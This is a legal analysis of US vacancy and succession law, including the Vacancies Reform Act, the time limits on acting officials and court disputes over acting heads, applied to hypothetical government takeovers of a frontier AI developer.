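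In *L.M.-M. v. Cuccinelli* (2020), Judge Randolph Moss of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Cuccinelli had never been a first assistant, because a first assistant has to assist someone. Cuccinelli had been in charge since his first day, in a job designed so that he would never work under a director. Moss did not need to decide whether a genuine deputy appointed after the vacancy could take over. If an administration created a "principal deputy for AI operations" on takeover day and gave the job to the company's chief executive, it would be repeating Cuccinelli's appointment almost exactly.

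Appeals courts reached the broader question through disputes over U.S. attorneys, who are the chief federal prosecutors in their districts and need Senate confirmation. A separate statute lets the Attorney General appoint an interim U.S. attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose one. In 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi kept several interim appointees in charge beyond 120 days by making them first assistants to the vacant U.S. attorney posts.

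In New Jersey, the confirmed U.S. attorney resigned at the end of President Biden's term, and the first assistant, Vikas Khanna, served as acting U.S. attorney until 3 March 2025, according to the trial court's opinion on FindLaw. Alina Habba, formerly President Trump's personal lawyer, later became interim U.S. attorney. The district's judges declined to extend her term and appointed her first assistant instead. Attorney General Pam Bondi fired the judges' choice, and Trump withdrew Habba's nomination for the permanent post, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ could soon ask Supreme Court to consider legal battle*. Bondi then named Habba first assistant.

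Defendants facing drug and firearm charges challenged Alina Habba's authority to serve as acting U.S. Attorney for New Jersey. In *United States v. Giraud* (December 2025), the Third Circuit held that only the first assistant in place when the vacancy arises takes over automatically. It also held that the ban on nominees serving in an acting role applied to Habba even though the President had withdrawn her nomination. A President who nominates the acting head by mistake may therefore be unable to fix the error by withdrawing the nomination. Habba resigned that month.

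Nevada's confirmed U.S. attorney resigned on 17 January 2025, and the first assistant, Sue Fahami, became acting U.S. attorney. Sigal Chattah took over as interim U.S. attorney on 1 April. On 28 July, two days before her 120-day term ran out, Chattah resigned and Attorney General Bondi made her first assistant. The Justice Department freed that position by giving the sitting first assistant the new title of "Executive U.S. Attorney", according to a brief in *United States v. Jackson* from NACDL, an association of criminal defense lawyers. The move in effect stopped Nevada's judges from choosing a replacement, as *Trump-Appointed Prosecutor Sigal Chattah Loses Appeals Court Fight* (Sutherland, 2026) explained.

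On 17 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled unanimously that Chattah had not become acting U.S. attorney, and upheld an order barring her from supervising three prosecutions. It did not decide whether the indictments were valid. The ruling concerned only Nevada, but it binds federal trial courts across the western states, including California, where a district court had already ruled against the acting U.S. attorney in Los Angeles in *United States v. Ramirez* (2025).

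The Second Circuit's *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* (2026) concerned John Sarcone, whose interim term as U.S. attorney for the Northern District of New York expired on 14 July 2025. The district's judges did not choose a replacement. The Justice Department moved the first assistant to another job and gave Sarcone that position. According to its paperwork, it appointed him so that he would serve as acting U.S. attorney for 210 days.

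In August, Sarcone obtained grand jury subpoenas for records of two lawsuits by New York's attorney general, Letitia James, including one against Trump. On 21 August 2026 the Second Circuit ruled 2–1 that Sarcone had no authority to obtain them. In all three cases the appeals courts also rejected the department's fallback argument that Bondi had delegated the office's powers to the appointee.

### The arguments over automatic succession

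Section 3345(a)(1) provides that when an officer "dies, resigns, or is otherwise unable to perform" the job, the first assistant "shall" perform it. Miller and Judge Guido Calabresi, who wrote the Second Circuit's opinion, took this to describe the single moment when the officer dies or resigns, at which only one person can be first assistant. The Act's time limit also runs from the date of the vacancy. Miller noted that in Nevada the government was claiming an automatic succession had taken place 192 days after the resignation that triggered it. Calabresi compared the rule to the vice presidency, where the person who is Vice President when the President dies succeeds, and nobody who becomes Vice President later has a claim.

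The Justice Department's reply, which Judge Michael Park accepted in his dissent in the New York case, begins with the change from "his first assistant" in the old law, meaning the departed officer's, to "the first assistant to the office" in the 1998 Act. On this reading, a deputy appointed after the officer left still counts as an assistant to the office.

Calabresi said Congress adopted the new wording to drop the male pronoun and to match the rest of the section, which refers to offices throughout. Park had the stronger argument about the pronoun, because the first draft of the Act already used the gender-neutral phrase "first assistant of such officer" and Congress changed it anyway.

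The department also relied on the Act's present tense, arguing that an officer who "is" unable to serve remains unable for as long as the vacancy lasts, and that performing a job takes time. Park added that the same opening words govern the President's power to choose a confirmed official or a senior employee, which everyone agrees the President may use months into a vacancy. Calabresi answered that a vacancy makes the first assistant take over at once, because the Act says "shall", but gives the President a power to choose, because it says "may".

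Congress expressly required senior employees, and first assistants who want to act while nominated, to have served before the vacancy. It included no such words in the default rule. Sauer and colleagues cite a separate law on inspectors general, which defines the first assistant as the person in the position the day before the vacancy. But Congress added that definition in 2022, so it is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 1998.

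The dispute would be close on the wording alone, but the rest of the section makes the government's reading much harder to accept. Congress let only the President depart from the default, and only by choosing Senate-confirmed officials or people with recent experience in the agency. On the government's reading, an agency head could put almost anyone in charge by naming them first assistant, and would have a freer choice than the President.

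Miller noted that more than 200 Justice Department officers need Senate confirmation, but only two of them have first assistants who also need it. Park replied that the deputies to most department heads do need confirmation, so a President could not use the tactic to install an acting Secretary of State. A President could still use it for lower offices, including the one in Example A.

The government's best practical argument is about continuity of leadership. Sauer and colleagues imagine a biological attack that kills the director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose principal deputy takes over and then also dies. On the courts' reading, the next deputy does not succeed automatically, and nobody can act as director until the President chooses someone. The same gap could arise at a nationalised AI developer during an emergency. But the President can end it by signing a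 designation, and an administration can reduce the risk by deciding in advance whom to designate.

The history of the Act mostly supports the courts' reading. Bill Lann Lee's appointment to the Civil Rights Division provoked Congress in 1997. Lee had first become principal deputy to an acting head, who then resigned. Senator Strom Thurmond, who later co-sponsored the Act, complained to the Attorney General that Lee could not become first assistant "after the office was vacant". It would be odd if Congress had responded by legalising the manoeuvre. Park disputes the parallel because the Attorney General had relied on a power to delegate when appointing Lee.

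Congress's decision to add senior employees to the list of eligible officials is harder for the government to explain. Lieberman complained that under the draft, a first assistant could apparently take over only if in place "at the time of the vacancy". He later welcomed the final bill, saying it had solved the shortage of eligible people by letting the President choose senior staff. If first assistants appointed after the vacancy could have served, there would have been no shortage. The government cites Senator Fred Thompson, the bill's main author, who said the new wording would "depersonalize" the first assistant. Two sentences later, as Miller pointed out, Thompson said the change was not meant to alter the case law on the term.

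### Twenty-five years of practice

Finally, the Justice Department argues that administrations of both parties have appointed first assistants this way since 2001, and that Congress never stopped them. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in 1999 that a person must be first assistant when the vacancy occurs. It reversed itself in 2001, after the first change of President under the new Act, and GAO agreed that December.

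Sauer and colleagues say the department has since found 31 examples in its own ranks under Presidents Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden, and has probably missed others because of poor record-keeping. Noel Francisco and Elizabeth Prelogar each served as acting Solicitor General on this basis. The acting Deputy Attorney General and the acting heads of the Criminal and Civil Divisions at the start of the Biden administration also served on this basis.

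The Ninth Circuit gave this practice no weight. The government had offered it only three examples, and Miller called the evidence "profoundly underwhelming". The Second Circuit, which had the longer list, accepted that there were numerous examples but noted that none predated the 2001 reversal. It thought they proved only that Presidents had kept testing the Act's limits.

That seems too dismissive, given that GAO works for Congress and had endorsed the practice. Even so, *SW General* is a bad precedent for the government. In that case too, the Justice Department and GAO agreed, Presidents of both parties followed their advice, and the Senate did not object. The government could cite 112 nominations and still lost. The Office of Legal Counsel's reversal also rested partly on reading the ban on nominees to cover only first assistants, which the Supreme Court rejected in 2017.

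### What a takeover could rely on now

The Justice Department has asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter. In the Nevada petition, No. 26-304, filed in September 2026, Sauer and colleagues warned that the rulings would cause chaos at the next change of President, when officials and their deputies usually leave together. They also counted 14 U.S. attorney's offices, five of them in the Ninth Circuit, led by first assistants appointed after the vacancy arose. A second petition by Sauer, Duva and colleagues, No. 26-348, also titled *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, raises the same questions in the New York case.

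Sheehan (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to Weigh Chattah's Fight to Lead Nevada Prosecutors* that, as of 20 November, the Supreme Court had not yet decided whether to hear the Nevada dispute. Both petitions were listed for the justices' private conference on 4 December.

If the Court took the case and sided with the government, the Secretary of Commerce in Example A could put the developer's chief executive in charge after all by naming the executive first assistant, though the time limit and the ban on nominees would still apply. Until then, the tactic is a poor choice for a takeover. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and a company there could probably sue locally to challenge its new federal head, before a judge bound by the Ninth Circuit's decision. The President does not need to take that risk, because many confirmed officials and senior Commerce employees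 are eligible.

The President would have far fewer candidates in Example B, even if the Act applies to the new office. Under the appeals courts' reasoning, a deputy appointed after 1 March would not become acting Administrator. If the agency stood alone, it would have no eligible senior employees either, so the President could choose only an official whom the Senate has confirmed to another post. If Congress placed the agency inside the Commerce Department, that department's senior employees would also be eligible.

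## How long an acting head may serve

The Vacancies Act lets an acting head serve for 210 days, plus more time for each of the first two nominations the President sends to the Senate. A President who times both nominations well can keep an acting head in charge of a seized AI developer for more than two years without the Senate confirming anyone.

### The first 210 days

Section 3346 of the U.S. Code, *Time limitation*, lets an acting officer serve "for no longer than 210 days beginning on the date the vacancy occurs". In Example A, the Under Secretary resigns on 1 March 2027. If that is day 1, day 210 is 26 September 2027.

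The time limit applies to the vacancy as a whole, so replacing an acting official does not restart it, even if that official resigned. Suppose the Under Secretary's deputy runs the company for 100 days, until 8 June, and the President then names the Secretary of Energy as acting head. The Secretary may serve only the remaining 110 days. According to the Congressional Research Service, courts that have considered the question agree that a vacancy occurs when the Senate-confirmed officer leaves, not when an acting official does.

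Government lawyers differ by one day in how they count the time limit. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* (2023), a decision about the acting head of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), counts the first day because the period begins "on" that date. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel leaves that day out in *Federal Vacancies Reform Act’s Application to a Vacancy for Which Prior Presidents* (2022), which would make the limit in Example A 27 September. GAO's count fits the Act's wording better, and a government that follows it will stay within the limit under either method.

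The limit also moves if the last day of a 210-day period falls when the Senate is not in session. Under section 3348(c), it becomes the second day on which the Senate is next in session and receiving nominations. For a period ending on Sunday 26 September 2027, the acting head could serve until Tuesday 28 September if the Senate met on the Monday and Tuesday. A month-long recess would extend the limit by about a month.

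If an officer leaves after Congress has adjourned *sine die* (without setting a date to return), the 210 days begin when the Senate reconvenes.

The time limits do not apply to "a vacancy caused by sickness". If the Under Secretary fell seriously ill but kept the office, the deputy could run the company for as long as the illness lasted, and the President would not need to nominate anyone. An administration would be unwise to rely on this exception after a resignation on health grounds. Sickness arguably caused that vacancy too, but the Congressional Research Service describes sickness as a form of temporary absence, and the exception makes most sense for an officer who may come back.

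### How nominations add time

An acting officer may serve while the President's first or second nomination for the office is pending in the Senate. If the Senate rejects or returns the nomination, or the President withdraws it, an acting officer may serve for another 210 days. A third nomination does not extend the time allowed.

Under the Act, a President who resubmits the same person after a routine return by the Senate uses up another nomination. President Trump nominated Ronald Vitiello to lead ICE in August 2018, the Senate returned the nomination in January 2019, and Trump nominated him again two weeks later. GAO counted these as the second and third nominations for the office because Trump had earlier nominated someone else.

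Congress designed these rules to press the President, not the Senate, to act. The Senate committee wrote in 1998 that the time limit was meant "to encourage that a nomination be forwarded". Once the President has nominated someone, any further delay is largely the Senate's doing, and Congress did not want the office left empty in the meantime.

The Senate cannot remove an acting head by refusing to confirm the nominee. Even a vote to reject the nominee lets the acting head serve another 210 days. Under these rules, the Senate can end the service early only by confirming someone. A separate law does bar the government from paying a rejected nominee to fill the post.

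### Reviving acting service after the limit

A President who misses the first deadline can still restore an acting head by nominating someone later. Suppose the President in Example A nominates nobody until 1 December 2027. The acting head must stop serving when the first period ends in late September, and the office has no acting head in October or November. On 1 December acting service becomes lawful again and may continue while the nomination is pending. The same applies if the 210 days after a failed first nomination run out before the President makes a second.

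Six federal appeals courts, all in disputes with the Social Security Administration, have accepted that an acting officer whose 210 days have run out can resume service once the President submits a nomination. Section 3346 joins the initial 210 days and the pending-nomination period with the word "or", and the second period starts "from the date of such nomination", whether or not the first is still running. The Senate committee also wrote that after a nomination "the acting officer can resume service", which implies that the officer may have stopped. A company challenging its federal head could argue that this reading makes the time limit mean little, but it would probably lose on this point.

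The gap still matters. The later nomination does not validate anything that a supposed acting head did unlawfully in October or November.

### Example A with two failed nominations

In the timetable below, the President makes each nomination about a week before time runs out, and the Senate returns both without a vote.

| Date | Event | How long an acting head may serve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The Under Secretary resigns | Until 26 September 2027 |
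| 20 September 2027 | The President makes a first nomination | While the nomination is pending |
| 3 January 2028 | The Senate returns it | Until 31 July 2028 |
| 24 July 2028 | The President makes a second nomination | While the nomination is pending |
| 3 January 2029 | The Senate returns it | Until 1 August 2029 |

The last date is 884 days after the resignation. The Senate would have had a nominee to consider for only 268 of those days, and an acting head would have run the company for the other 616 with no nomination pending.

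The total could easily be longer, because the Act does not limit how long a nomination may stay pending. If the Senate were in recess on 1 August 2029, the final date would also move to the second day after its return. The same acting head could serve throughout, as long as the President nominated other people for the post.

### Russell Vought at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

President Trump used a nomination in this way at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending. Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office and wanted to close the bureau, became its acting director in early 2025. Trump nominated Jonathan McKernan as permanent director but withdrew the nomination after choosing him for a Treasury post. The withdrawal became official on 12 May 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump nominates Stuart Levenbach to head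 CFPB* (2025), so Vought's next 210 days would have ended in early December.

On 18 November Trump nominated Stuart Levenbach, one of Vought's aides at the budget office. Levenbach handled natural resources, energy, science and water, and had no background in consumer finance. A bureau spokesperson told reporters that the nomination was a technical step to extend Vought's tenure, according to Payments Dive.

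The Senate let the nomination lapse and gave no explanation. According to American Banker's *With CFPB nominee lapse, Vought continues as acting director*, nominations the Senate has not acted on go back to the President automatically when it adjourns or takes a recess of more than 30 days. Levenbach's went back on 3 January 2026, after 46 days, which let Vought serve until 1 August. The nomination extended his time in charge by almost eight months.

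Section 3346 requires only that the President submit a nomination. An opponent could argue that a nomination made just to extend an acting official's service is not a real one, and the argument has some force, since Congress offered the extra time to get permanent officers into place. But a court would have to examine the President's motives to decide which nominations were sincere. The Senate could also have ended Vought's service by confirming Levenbach.

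In June 2026 Trump nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive and former deputy director of the bureau. Some observers suspected another attempt to prolong Vought's tenure, but Consumer Finance Monitor's *Trump nominates Brian Johnson to lead CFPB* (2026) pointed out that this was the third nomination, so it could not extend it past 1 August.

Mark Paoletta became acting director that day, according to the CFPB's *Mark Paoletta, Acting Director* page. (It was a Saturday, so Vought might have been able to serve a little longer if the Senate was not sitting.) The administration had prepared for the change by making Paoletta deputy director, as Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Reshuffles Senior Officials in Prelude to Vought’s Exit* reported. Under the bureau's own succession law, the deputy stands in for an absent director.

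Vought lost his title because of the limit, but perhaps not much of his influence. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Paoletta becomes CFPB acting director* (2026) expected no change in policy and cited a Semafor report that Vought would stay on as a senior adviser until the Senate confirmed Johnson. The Senate Banking Committee approved Johnson 13 to 11 on 17 September, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026). The full Senate had still not confirmed him in early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson to be the Director* (2026) urged senators to do so.

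### If a new President takes office in January 2029

Congress gave new Presidents extra time because they have hundreds of posts to fill at once. Section 3349a applies if an office is vacant on inauguration day or becomes vacant in the 60 days beginning that day. The initial 210 days start 90 days after the inauguration or the vacancy, whichever is later. An acting officer may also serve during those 90 days, which gives about 300 days in all. A re-elected President gets no extra time, because the section applies only when the person taking the oath was not already President.

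If a new President takes office on 20 January 2029, 17 days after the Senate returns the second nomination in Example A, the new 210-day period begins on 20 April. It ends on 15 November by GAO's count, or 16 November by the Justice Department's. The new President can therefore keep an acting head at the company for three and a half months beyond 1 August. By 15 November, the office will have gone 990 days without a confirmed Under Secretary.

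GAO and the Justice Department disagree about whether the new President could gain more time by nominating someone. GAO says no, because the nomination would be the third for the office. The Justice Department says that a new President's first nomination counts as a first nomination, even if earlier Presidents made nominations for the same office.

The dispute arose over the inspector general of the Defense Department, a post that had been vacant since January 2016. Presidents Obama and Trump each made two unsuccessful nominations, and President Biden made a fifth in November 2021. GAO concluded in 2022 that an acting inspector general could not serve on the basis of the fifth nomination. The Office of Legal Counsel disagreed in October 2022, concluding that the Act's full sequence of periods for acting service was available again under Biden.

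Read literally, section 3349a changes only the date on which a 210-day period begins. The Justice Department reasoned that this change would not help a new President at all if two failed nominations had already ended all acting service, and that Congress cannot have intended that result. It concluded that the section must lift the earlier bar. Once the section does so for the first 210 days, the department argued, it makes sense to restart the nomination periods too. Otherwise a new President could nominate someone promptly and still lose the acting officer while the Senate was considering the nominee.

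GAO answers that the initial period and the nomination periods are separate grants of time, so restarting one does not require restarting the others, and that section 3349a does not mention nominations. GAO also doubted that the problem was large. When it checked in May 2022, earlier Presidents had made two or more nominations for fewer than 25 of the vacant posts.

GAO's reading fits the text better. Appeals courts ruling on late nominations have also treated the periods as independent, which weakens the Justice Department's claim that they form a single sequence. The department has the stronger argument about purpose, because under its reading a new President has the usual reason to nominate someone quickly. An administration would probably follow its own lawyers, who do not regard GAO's decisions as binding, but a company that sued could ask a court to adopt GAO's view.

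Under GAO's reading, acting service in Example A ends on 15 November 2029, even if the new President has a nominee before the Senate. Under the Justice Department's reading, the new President could make two more nominations. If the Senate returned them on 3 January 2030 and 3 January 2031, an acting head could serve until 1 August 2031, nearly four and a half years after the Under Secretary resigned.

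### What happens when time runs out

When no further period of acting service is available, section 3348 provides that the office "shall remain vacant". Under the Vacancies Act, only the head of the agency may then perform the office's exclusive duties, which are those that a statute or regulation reserves to the officeholder alone.

In Example A, the head of the agency is the Secretary of Commerce. Suppose a Commerce Department regulation allows only the Under Secretary to approve the release of a new model. After the last day of acting service, the Secretary would have to decide on each release personally, because an approval signed by the former acting head would have no legal force. That might be difficult for a Secretary who also has a department to run, but the company could still get releases approved.

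The rest of the work could go on much as before if the department delegated it. *Federal Vacancies Guide* (Piper 2024), a handbook for presidential transition teams, describes how officials whose time has expired drop the word "acting" and continue as "performing the duties of" the office. Piper says they can do this because most Senate-confirmed offices have very few exclusive duties. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the director of ICE had none. For such an office, the end of acting service may change little beyond the title if the courts accept the delegation.

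The consequences are more serious when the vacant office is the head of the agency, because nobody is left who may perform its exclusive duties. This problem would arise in Example B if Congress made the Frontier AI Administration an independent agency. If the Act covers the new office, the first 210 days would presumably run from 1 March 2027, the day the office came into existence. If the President had not nominated anyone by the end of that period, nobody could make a decision that the statute reserved to the Administrator, such as whether to begin a large training run.

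A first or second nomination would make acting service possible again. Unless another statute provided for an acting head, the office would stay empty after two failed nominations until the Senate confirmed someone, the President made a recess appointment or a new President took office. If Congress had instead placed the Frontier AI Administration inside the Commerce Department, the Secretary could make the reserved decisions while the office was empty.

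## When another succession law supplies the acting head

Some Senate-confirmed offices have their own succession laws. Such a law may make someone other than the person designated under the Vacancies Act the acting head, and may let the acting head serve as long as the office is vacant. The Vacancies Act's limits on eligibility and time might therefore not apply to whoever runs a seized AI developer.

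Section 3347, the exclusivity rule, makes an exception for a statute that "expressly" provides for acting service in a specified office. The statute may name the official who takes over or let the President, a court or the head of an executive department choose one. A statute that only grants a general power to delegate does not qualify.

In 1998 the Senate committee listed about forty of these laws, according to the Congressional Research Service. They tend to name one official, usually the deputy, and often set no time limit. Under the Labor Department's law, the Deputy Secretary performs the Secretary's duties "until a successor is appointed". Julie Su ran the department under that law from March 2023 to January 2025, although the Senate never confirmed her as Secretary. Two trial courts held that the Vacancies Reform Act's 210-day limit did not apply to her.

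The Federal Housing Finance Agency is a closer precedent for a takeover, because it has held the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship since 2008. When its director leaves, the President must choose one of the agency's three deputy directors to serve as acting director until a successor takes office. Edward DeMarco was acting director for more than four years. In *Rop v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2022), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that no time limit applied to his service.

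Other succession laws are stricter than the Vacancies Act. An acting general counsel who serves under the National Labor Relations Board's own statute may stay only forty days while Congress is in session, unless the President nominates someone.

The choice of succession law can also affect whether a nominee may serve as acting head. The Vacancies Act's ban on nominees applies to people who act "under this section", so by its terms it does not cover someone who acts under a different statute.

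The disputes below arose because a succession law pointed to one person and the administration installed another.

### Two acting directors at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

Richard Cordray, the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, resigned effective at midnight on Friday 24 November 2017. At noon that day he appointed the bureau's chief of staff, Leandra English, as deputy director, a post that had been vacant since August 2015. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, which created the bureau, the deputy "shall" serve as acting director "in the absence or unavailability of the Director". That evening the White House announced that President Trump had used the Vacancies Act to name Mick Mulvaney, the Senate-confirmed head of the White House budget office, as acting director.

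Mulvaney moved into the director's office on Monday, with the support of the bureau's general counsel and the heads of its six divisions. English, who had sued the day before, kept emailing staff as acting director, and Mulvaney emailed back asking her to stop.

English argued that Congress had settled the matter with the word "shall". Dodd-Frank was also newer than the Vacancies Act and dealt with this one office, and courts usually prefer the later, more specific law when two conflict. An earlier version of the Dodd-Frank bill would have used the Vacancies Act to fill a vacant directorship, but Congress dropped that language and gave the bureau a deputy instead. English also argued that a White House official could not lead a bureau that Congress had made independent.

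The Office of Legal Counsel's *Designating an Acting Director of the Bureau of Consumer Financial Protection* (2017) presents the government's case that the Vacancies Act remains one way to fill a vacancy, though no longer the exclusive way, when another succession law exists. The Senate committee wrote in 1998 that the Act would "continue to provide an alternative procedure" for offices with their own laws. Several of those laws use the word "shall", but so does the Vacancies Act's own rule for first assistants, which the President may override.

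In *English v. Trump* (2018), Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to remove Mulvaney. He held that the "shall" in Dodd-Frank was "implicitly qualified" by the "may" in the Vacancies Act. Dodd-Frank applied federal laws about officers to the bureau unless Congress "expressly" provided otherwise, and it did not mention the President's power to name an acting director. Kelly gave little weight to the dropped language because Congress had not explained the change. He found nothing in Dodd-Frank that barred the budget director from also serving as acting director.

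Kelly was troubled by the consequences of English's argument. The law then protected the bureau's director from dismissal without cause. If that protection also covered an acting director, Cordray could have picked almost anyone as his successor, and the President could hardly have removed them. This concern matters much less now because the Supreme Court struck down the director's protection in 2020, but the argument from the text does not depend on it.

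English dropped her appeal in July 2018, so the decision remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge. An appeals court had already accepted the same basic reading of section 3347 in *Hooks v. Kitsap Tenant Support Services* (2016), which concerned the labor board's general counsel. But the board's statute lets the President choose an acting general counsel, so the court did not have to consider a law that names someone other than the President's choice.

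When both the Vacancies Reform Act and another succession law cover an office, the President may use either one unless Congress has clearly ruled it out. An official who opposed the takeover of an AI company therefore could not keep the takeover out of the President's control by promoting a like-minded deputy on their last day in office.

Kelly also doubted whether a resignation counts as an "absence or unavailability", since both words usually describe something temporary. The Office of Legal Counsel thought it did, but admitted the question was "not free from doubt". The question matters more now than in 2018 because Mark Paoletta, the acting director since August 2026, became deputy only after the vacancy arose. His authority therefore seems to depend on Dodd-Frank, which has no express time limit for the deputy but may not cover a vacancy at all.

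### Matthew Whitaker at the Justice Department

Attorney General Jeff Sessions resigned at President Trump's request on 7 November 2018. Under 28 U.S.C. 508, the succession law for the office, the Deputy Attorney General "may exercise all the duties" of the Attorney General when the office is vacant. The Senate had confirmed the deputy, Rod Rosenstein, who was supervising the special counsel's investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump instead used the Vacancies Act to name Sessions's chief of staff, Matthew Whitaker, as acting Attorney General. Whitaker held no Senate-confirmed office, but he qualified under the Act as a senior employee who had worked in the department for more than a year.

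Maryland challenged the choice within a week, in a lawsuit it had already brought over the Affordable Care Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Who Can Serve as Acting Attorney General* (2018) summarises its argument that the two laws could not both govern the succession, so the more specific one had to prevail. (Opponents also argued that the Constitution does not let an unconfirmed official head a department.)

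Whitaker's opponents had a better argument from the statute's history than from its wording. The earlier Vacancies Act let Presidents override the default successor for most offices but expressly excluded the office of Attorney General. *The Vacancies Act and an Acting Attorney General*, a law journal article, argues that Congress kept this exclusion in 1998 by including it in a broader exemption for every office with an automatic succession law.

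The Office of Legal Counsel's *Designating an Acting Attorney General* (2018) draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The Senate committee's draft would have kept the special treatment of the Attorney General, and Congress's decision to leave it out of the enacted version is strong evidence for the opinion's conclusion. Congress also listed the offices it wanted to exclude altogether in section 3349c, and the Attorney General's is not among them.

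The office also relied on the wording of section 508, under which the deputy "may" take over and is the "first assistant" for the purposes of the Vacancies Act. This suggests that the two laws work together. But the "first assistant" reference is weaker evidence than it looks, because it has been in section 508 since at least 1966, when the President had no power to have someone other than the deputy take over. It shows that the Act's default rule applies to the Attorney General's position, but not that Congress wanted the President to be able to override that rule.

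*Initial Reactions to OLC's Opinion on the Whitaker Designation*, by legal scholars writing for Just Security, called the statutory question difficult and the government's answer "possibly (but not certainly) correct". Courts have been more confident. In December 2018 Whitaker signed a rule banning bump stocks, devices that make a semi-automatic rifle fire much faster, and gun owners sued. A trial judge in Washington held that section 508 did not stop the President from using the Vacancies Act. In *Guedes v. ATF* (2019), the D.C. Circuit upheld the result without deciding that question, because William Barr had ratified the rule after becoming Attorney General. The Congressional Research Service notes that a number of courts have agreed with the trial judge.

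A President may therefore choose an eligible subordinate over a confirmed deputy, even when a succession law names the deputy. If the Secretary of Energy resigned while running a seized AI developer, the President could put a senior Energy Department employee with 90 days' service in charge of both the department and the company.

### The wrong list at Homeland Security

The Homeland Security Act gives the President less choice over who serves as acting Secretary. If the offices of Secretary and Deputy Secretary are both vacant, the Under Secretary for Management becomes acting Secretary. The Secretary may designate who is next in line after the Under Secretary. Both rules apply "notwithstanding" the Vacancies Act, which courts take to mean that they override it. The statute doesn't limit how long an acting Secretary may serve.

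Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen resigned on 10 April 2019. The deputy's position had been vacant for a year, and the Under Secretary for Management left the same day, so Nielsen's own succession order determined who was next in line.

The order had separate provisions for two situations, as GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2020) explains. If the Secretary died, resigned or could not do the job, the department would follow a list in a 2016 executive order. If the Secretary was unavailable during a disaster or other emergency, it would follow a list in Annex A of Nielsen's order. The two lists were identical until 9 April, when Nielsen changed Annex A but not the provision on resignations. By the time Nielsen resigned, the lists began as follows.

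| Place in line | If the Secretary resigns | If the Secretary is unavailable in a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deputy Secretary (vacant) | Deputy Secretary (vacant) |
| 2 | Under Secretary for Management (vacant) | Under Secretary for Management (vacant) |
| 3 | Head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (vacant) | Commissioner of Customs and Border Protection, Kevin McAleenan |
| 4 | Director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, Christopher Krebs | Head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (vacant) |

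Nielsen had resigned, so Krebs should have become acting Secretary. The department used the disaster list and installed McAleenan.

Seven months later McAleenan amended the order to apply Annex A to resignations and to add the Under Secretary for Strategy, Policy and Plans to the list. When McAleenan resigned on 13 November 2019, Chad Wolf held that post and became acting Secretary. Wolf then changed the succession order for the deputy's office so that Ken Cuccinelli could perform the deputy's duties.

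On 14 August 2020, GAO concluded that none of the three had a valid claim to these positions. McAleenan was never acting Secretary, so he could not amend the order. Wolf's claim depended on that amendment, and Cuccinelli's depended on Wolf's authority.

The department replied that Nielsen had plainly meant McAleenan to take over. Its general counsel had told Nielsen in a memo that signing the new Annex A would designate her "desired order of succession", and she signed it the day before she left. GAO acknowledged that the timing and Nielsen's farewell message might suggest that she had meant this, but held that the clear words of the order controlled. The department asked GAO to withdraw the decision, and GAO refused within days.

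GAO's reading was harsh, since Nielsen could have secured the result by changing one more sentence, but it was the sounder approach. The order was the only document in which she had legally designated anyone, and the public should not have to guess from a farewell message who runs a department.

GAO's decision did not have the force of law, as the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security leaders Wolf and Cuccinelli not legally appointed, watchdog says* (2020) pointed out, but it gave opponents of the department's policies a ready argument. Six court opinions between August 2020 and January 2021 found the succession unlawful, according to the Congressional Research Service, though several were preliminary rulings on who was likely to win. These were the main policies that courts blocked or set aside:

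- **Work permits for asylum seekers.** In September 2020 a Maryland judge blocked parts of new restrictions for members of two immigrant organisations. A judge in Washington struck down the rules in 2022.
- **Immigration fees.** Judges in California and Washington blocked a large increase in autumn 2020.
- **Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals.** This programme protects many people who came to the country as children from deportation. In November 2020 a New York judge ruled that Wolf had no authority to restrict it, and in December ordered the department to accept new applicants again.
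- **Asylum eligibility.** In January 2021 a California judge blocked a rule that would have made asylum much harder to obtain.
- **Investor visas.** In 2021 another California judge set aside a rule from McAleenan's time that raised the minimum investment.

The department tried to fix the succession in September 2020. By then the Senate had confirmed Peter Gaynor to lead the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which made him the senior official on the list that applied when a Secretary resigned. He signed a new order making Wolf acting Secretary, and Wolf ratified his own earlier decisions. A federal judge in Washington rejected the new order because it came from an acting Secretary. GAO had assumed that a lawful acting Secretary could change the line of succession, so the point is open to argument, but a government should not rely on it for control of an AI company.

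Courts will apply a succession order as written, even when its author clearly intended something else. One mistake can also invalidate the claims of later acting heads.

### If Commerce, Energy or Defense controlled the company

The departments most likely to control a seized developer are Commerce, which already tests advanced models; Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories; and Defense. In each, the Deputy Secretary takes over if the Secretary leaves, but the law that provides for this is not the same for all three.

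| Department | Law that puts the Deputy Secretary in charge | Time limit | Who follows the deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | The Vacancies Act, because the department appears to have no succession law for its Secretary | 210 days, plus time for nominations | Officials listed in an executive order |
| Energy | 42 U.S.C. 7132 | None in the statute | Officials in an order set by the Secretary |
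| Defense | 10 U.S.C. 132 | None in the statute | Officials listed in an executive order |

The Energy and Defense laws both provide that the deputy "shall" act, but neither overrides the Vacancies Act the way the Homeland Security Act does. Under the reasoning in *English*, the President could choose someone else. President Trump did so in November 2020, when he fired Defense Secretary Mark Esper and made Christopher Miller, the Senate-confirmed director of the National Counterterrorism Center, acting secretary instead of the Deputy Secretary.

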